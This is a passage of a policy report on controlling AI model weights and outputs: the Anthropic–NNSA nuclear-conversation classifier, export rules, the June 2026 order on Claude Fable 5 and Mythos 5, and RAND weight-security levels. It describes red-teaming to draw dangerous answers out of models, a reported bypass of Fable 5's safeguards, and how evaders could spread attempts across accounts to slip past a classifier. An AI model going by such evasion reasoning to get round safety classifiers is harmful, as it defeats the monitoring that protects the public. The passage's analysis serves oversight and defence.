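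### A filter for conversations about nuclear weapons

A company can also control what its model tells people without settling whether its weights are classified. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, had built a classifier for this purpose. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations with Claude into concerning and harmless ones.

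The two organisations faced a conflict over information. NNSA could not give Anthropic classified data, and Anthropic did not want to give NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they got round this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of them.
2. Using what they learned, they wrote a list of signs that separate a conversation about building weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
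3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, using examples from NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's verdicts matched the right labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and they repeated the cycle.

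The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its verdicts were right. Since every mistake was a missed concerning prompt, these figures show how the test was divided:

share of concerning prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%

With 300 prompts, that would mean about 219 concerning ones, 11 of which the classifier missed, and 81 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 81 prompts, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3.6%, by the usual 95% standard. Even a low rate matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If 100,000 users discuss nuclear subjects and ten of them want a weapon, a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with nine or ten of the dangerous ones.

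The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know about the classifier. This is a better test than the artificial prompts, though Anthropic does not report how many dangerous prompts the classifier missed.

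The missed 5.2% may be less serious than it looks, because Anthropic could close an account that was flagged repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of going unnoticed, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one past the classifier, but Anthropic would probably see about 19 flags from the same account. Monitoring would work less well against a foreign intelligence service, which could spread its attempts over many accounts.

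The method is useful for agencies generally, because a filter that lists secrets is itself secret. NNSA avoided this problem by describing what suspicious conversations look like, so uncleared engineers could build the filter. However, the classifier sorts conversations by subject and purpose, and cannot tell a correct secret from a wrong guess. It might flag a confused question that reveals nothing, or miss a true detail in a conversation that looks like coursework.

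The project shows that a company can control answers about a secret it is not allowed to know. It does not establish whether Claude's weights contain any Restricted Data. NNSA may have formed a view during its year of testing, but has no obvious reason to publish it.

### A rule based on computing power

The first US attempt to control the weights of advanced models used criteria that did not include what the weights contain. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added certain model weights to the list of items that companies need a licence to export. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered models with non-public weights that were trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

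Developers can estimate that number before training begins. For a language model, it is roughly

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The factor of six comes from the additions and multiplications needed to predict each token and then adjust the weights. Applied to three cases, it gives:

- eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens: 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold
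- one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens: about 1.0 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold
- one pass of fine-tuning on the intelligence agency's ten thousand reports, with eight billion weights and 10 million tokens: 4.8 × 10¹⁷

The agency's fine-tuning would therefore use about one two-hundred-millionth of the threshold, although it is the step that adds the secrets.

The rule had provisions against evasion. It could apply to weights trained abroad using American technology. It also instructed US cloud companies to be suspicious if the American subsidiary of a foreign firm paid them to train an advanced model and wanted the weights delivered.

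The rule exempted published weights, following the usual practice in export law of not restricting information that anyone can obtain. A licence requirement achieves nothing once a file is public. But the exemption also let a developer free a controlled model from the rule by publishing it, even though publishing exports the model to anyone who wants it.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, gives the main compliance date as 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new rule formally repealed the old one on 19 November 2026 and removed the export category for model weights. The text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing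 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that nobody had enforced the old one. There is therefore no evidence of how well a computing threshold for weights would have worked.

### Whether an answer is an export

Export law may apply to a model's answers even without a category for weights. The United States controls military information under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and information with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both cover information because of what it would help somebody make, such as a missile guidance system, whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

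The article reports an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, whose staff worked with a specialist who used to assess items under ITAR. They asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that ITAR would probably control in at least one weapons category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, and they kept the categories secret to avoid helping others. This makes the result hard to assess from outside, but the claim is modest and plausible.

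Both sets of regulations exclude information that is already public, which would cover many of a model's answers. The article gives three reasons why the exclusion may not apply. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. Some material on the internet does not meet ITAR's definition of the public domain, which lists particular routes such as libraries and bookshops. And an answer sent to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the question.

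The last reason is weaker when the model's answer repeats information that was already on a public web page. The first reason is much stronger, and the government used it against *The Progressive*.

If the article is right, the company that runs the model is probably the exporter and may be liable even if a user tricked the model. Compliance would be nearly impossible because experts can take hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and the decision depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. The article acknowledges this and recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive technologies, consider what foreign models can already do, and set expectations that companies can meet, which would be more useful than a formal duty that every company breaks.

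### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

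The order came in an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule or inviting comment. Just Security reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Fable 5's ability to find flaws in software prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had bypassed the model's safeguards, making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique had found a few minor, known flaws and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

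Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that such an order might control. Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. It arguably covers some dangerous answers. He doubts that it covers using a model over the internet, since the weights never leave the company's servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

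Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion by reading the regulations more closely. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or code.

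Commerce might reply that a foreign company could use distillation to train its own model on Fable's answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes that version. The comparison works as an argument about the current regulations, but it is less reassuring about security, since distillation can transfer useful abilities without reproducing the original weights.

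A control based on nationality would also have been easy to evade. R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that users can disguise their location and that the order did not stop Americans from forwarding answers abroad. The effect on staff was more certain, since even a narrower control on weights would, as Rozenshtein notes, keep foreign researchers away from the models they were hired to make safe.

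Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. No known court ruling has settled whether using a model counts as an export.

### Five levels of protection for weights

Once somebody decides that weights need guarding, the next decision is how strongly. The five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out at RAND in 2024 are defined by the attackers that the weights should withstand:

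| Level | Attackers to stop | Assumed budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

The recommended measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and limiting the connections through which they could be copied out. RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from governments.

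Some of these measures work better for large models than for small ones. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. If a data centre limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy the model, and staff might notice. At the same rate, a thief could copy a small add-on with 14 million weights, trained on one programme's secret reports, in 28 seconds. An agency should not assume that defences designed for frontier models will protect its own models.

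RAND's levels describe degrees of protection but don't specify which models need them. Each level is based on how capable a thief an agency has to stop, whereas a Secret label is based on how much damage a leak could do. Weights that contain one informant's name and weights that can find flaws in a power grid might both need level 4 for unrelated reasons.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to any paying customer, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

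According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when Fable's safeguards flag a question, a less capable model answers instead in most applications, with one model for cybersecurity and another for biology. Security teams and life science researchers whose work this disrupts can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default to check for misuse. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly on other work, since Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

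This is control by capability, but Anthropic applies it to users and answers. A capability label on the weights would have to cover both products, because they share one underlying model. Anyone who stole the weights would have Mythos, or something close to it, whichever product the server was running. The weights therefore need the protection that suits the more dangerous product, even if nearly all customers use the safer one.

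Safeguards on answers also lower the risk without removing it. In its June statement, Anthropic said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no method that bypassed them broadly, but that it expected someone eventually would. It aimed to make such methods narrow or expensive and to catch the people who used them. That may be good enough for abilities that are dangerous when used many times, such as writing malicious software. It is less suitable for protecting a nuclear design or an informant's name, because a single successful answer does the damage.

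### Rules on weights since the repeal

No federal export category for model weights is known to have replaced the one repealed in November 2026. The new rule instead requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to firms based in China or other listed countries. This makes it harder for those firms to train their own models but does not stop anyone from sending them finished weights. Commerce could still write to an individual company, as it did in June.

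Other federal measures concern testing. A June 2026 executive order relies on developers to volunteer their models for government tests before release, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published the framework for its new system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

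Illinois has a more direct rule. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that, from 1 January 2027, large frontier developers there must protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Because the duty depends on who developed the model, it would not cover a small specialist model from a university laboratory, however dangerous.

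### What each trigger catches and misses

A rule for guarding weights needs a trigger that determines which models it covers. The table compares three triggers on four hypothetical models whose weights are not public. The trigger based on computing power uses the repealed threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Model | Source of training data | Computing power | Tested ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's summariser, which has memorised an informant's name | Caught | Missed | Missed |
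| A very large model that can work out a weapon design from public physics | Missed | Caught | Caught, if the testers know what to look for |
| A small biological model trained on public virus data | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the tests cover the right viruses |
| A very large model that is good only at translation | Correctly left alone | Caught needlessly | Correctly left alone |

A rule based on the source of the training data is the only one that reliably covers the summariser. It does not cover either of the dangerous models trained on public data, and better records would not change that, because they would correctly show that nobody used a secret document.

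Computing power is easy to measure and hard to dispute, and a developer knows it before training starts. But it is only a rough sign of ability, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold. Distillation into smaller models makes computing power less reliable still. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

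Tested ability is the criterion that most closely matches the actual danger, and it would cover a small dangerous model as readily as a large one. But somebody has to think of the right test and carry it out well. The June dispute shows how much can depend on the test, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about what one demonstration proved. If other public models could do the same thing, a consistent rule would have covered them too. Testing also comes late, since somebody could steal the weights before anyone knows what they can do. A developer could shorten that delay by testing saved copies during training, and could guard every large run strictly until the results are in.

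Testing a model's nuclear knowledge is also difficult because the people able to grade the answers hold clearances and the correct answers are Restricted Data. NNSA can tell a company that its model failed, but may be unable to say which answer was dangerous or why. The company would have to accept the result without seeing the evidence, and anyone who later wanted to challenge the result couldn't see it either.
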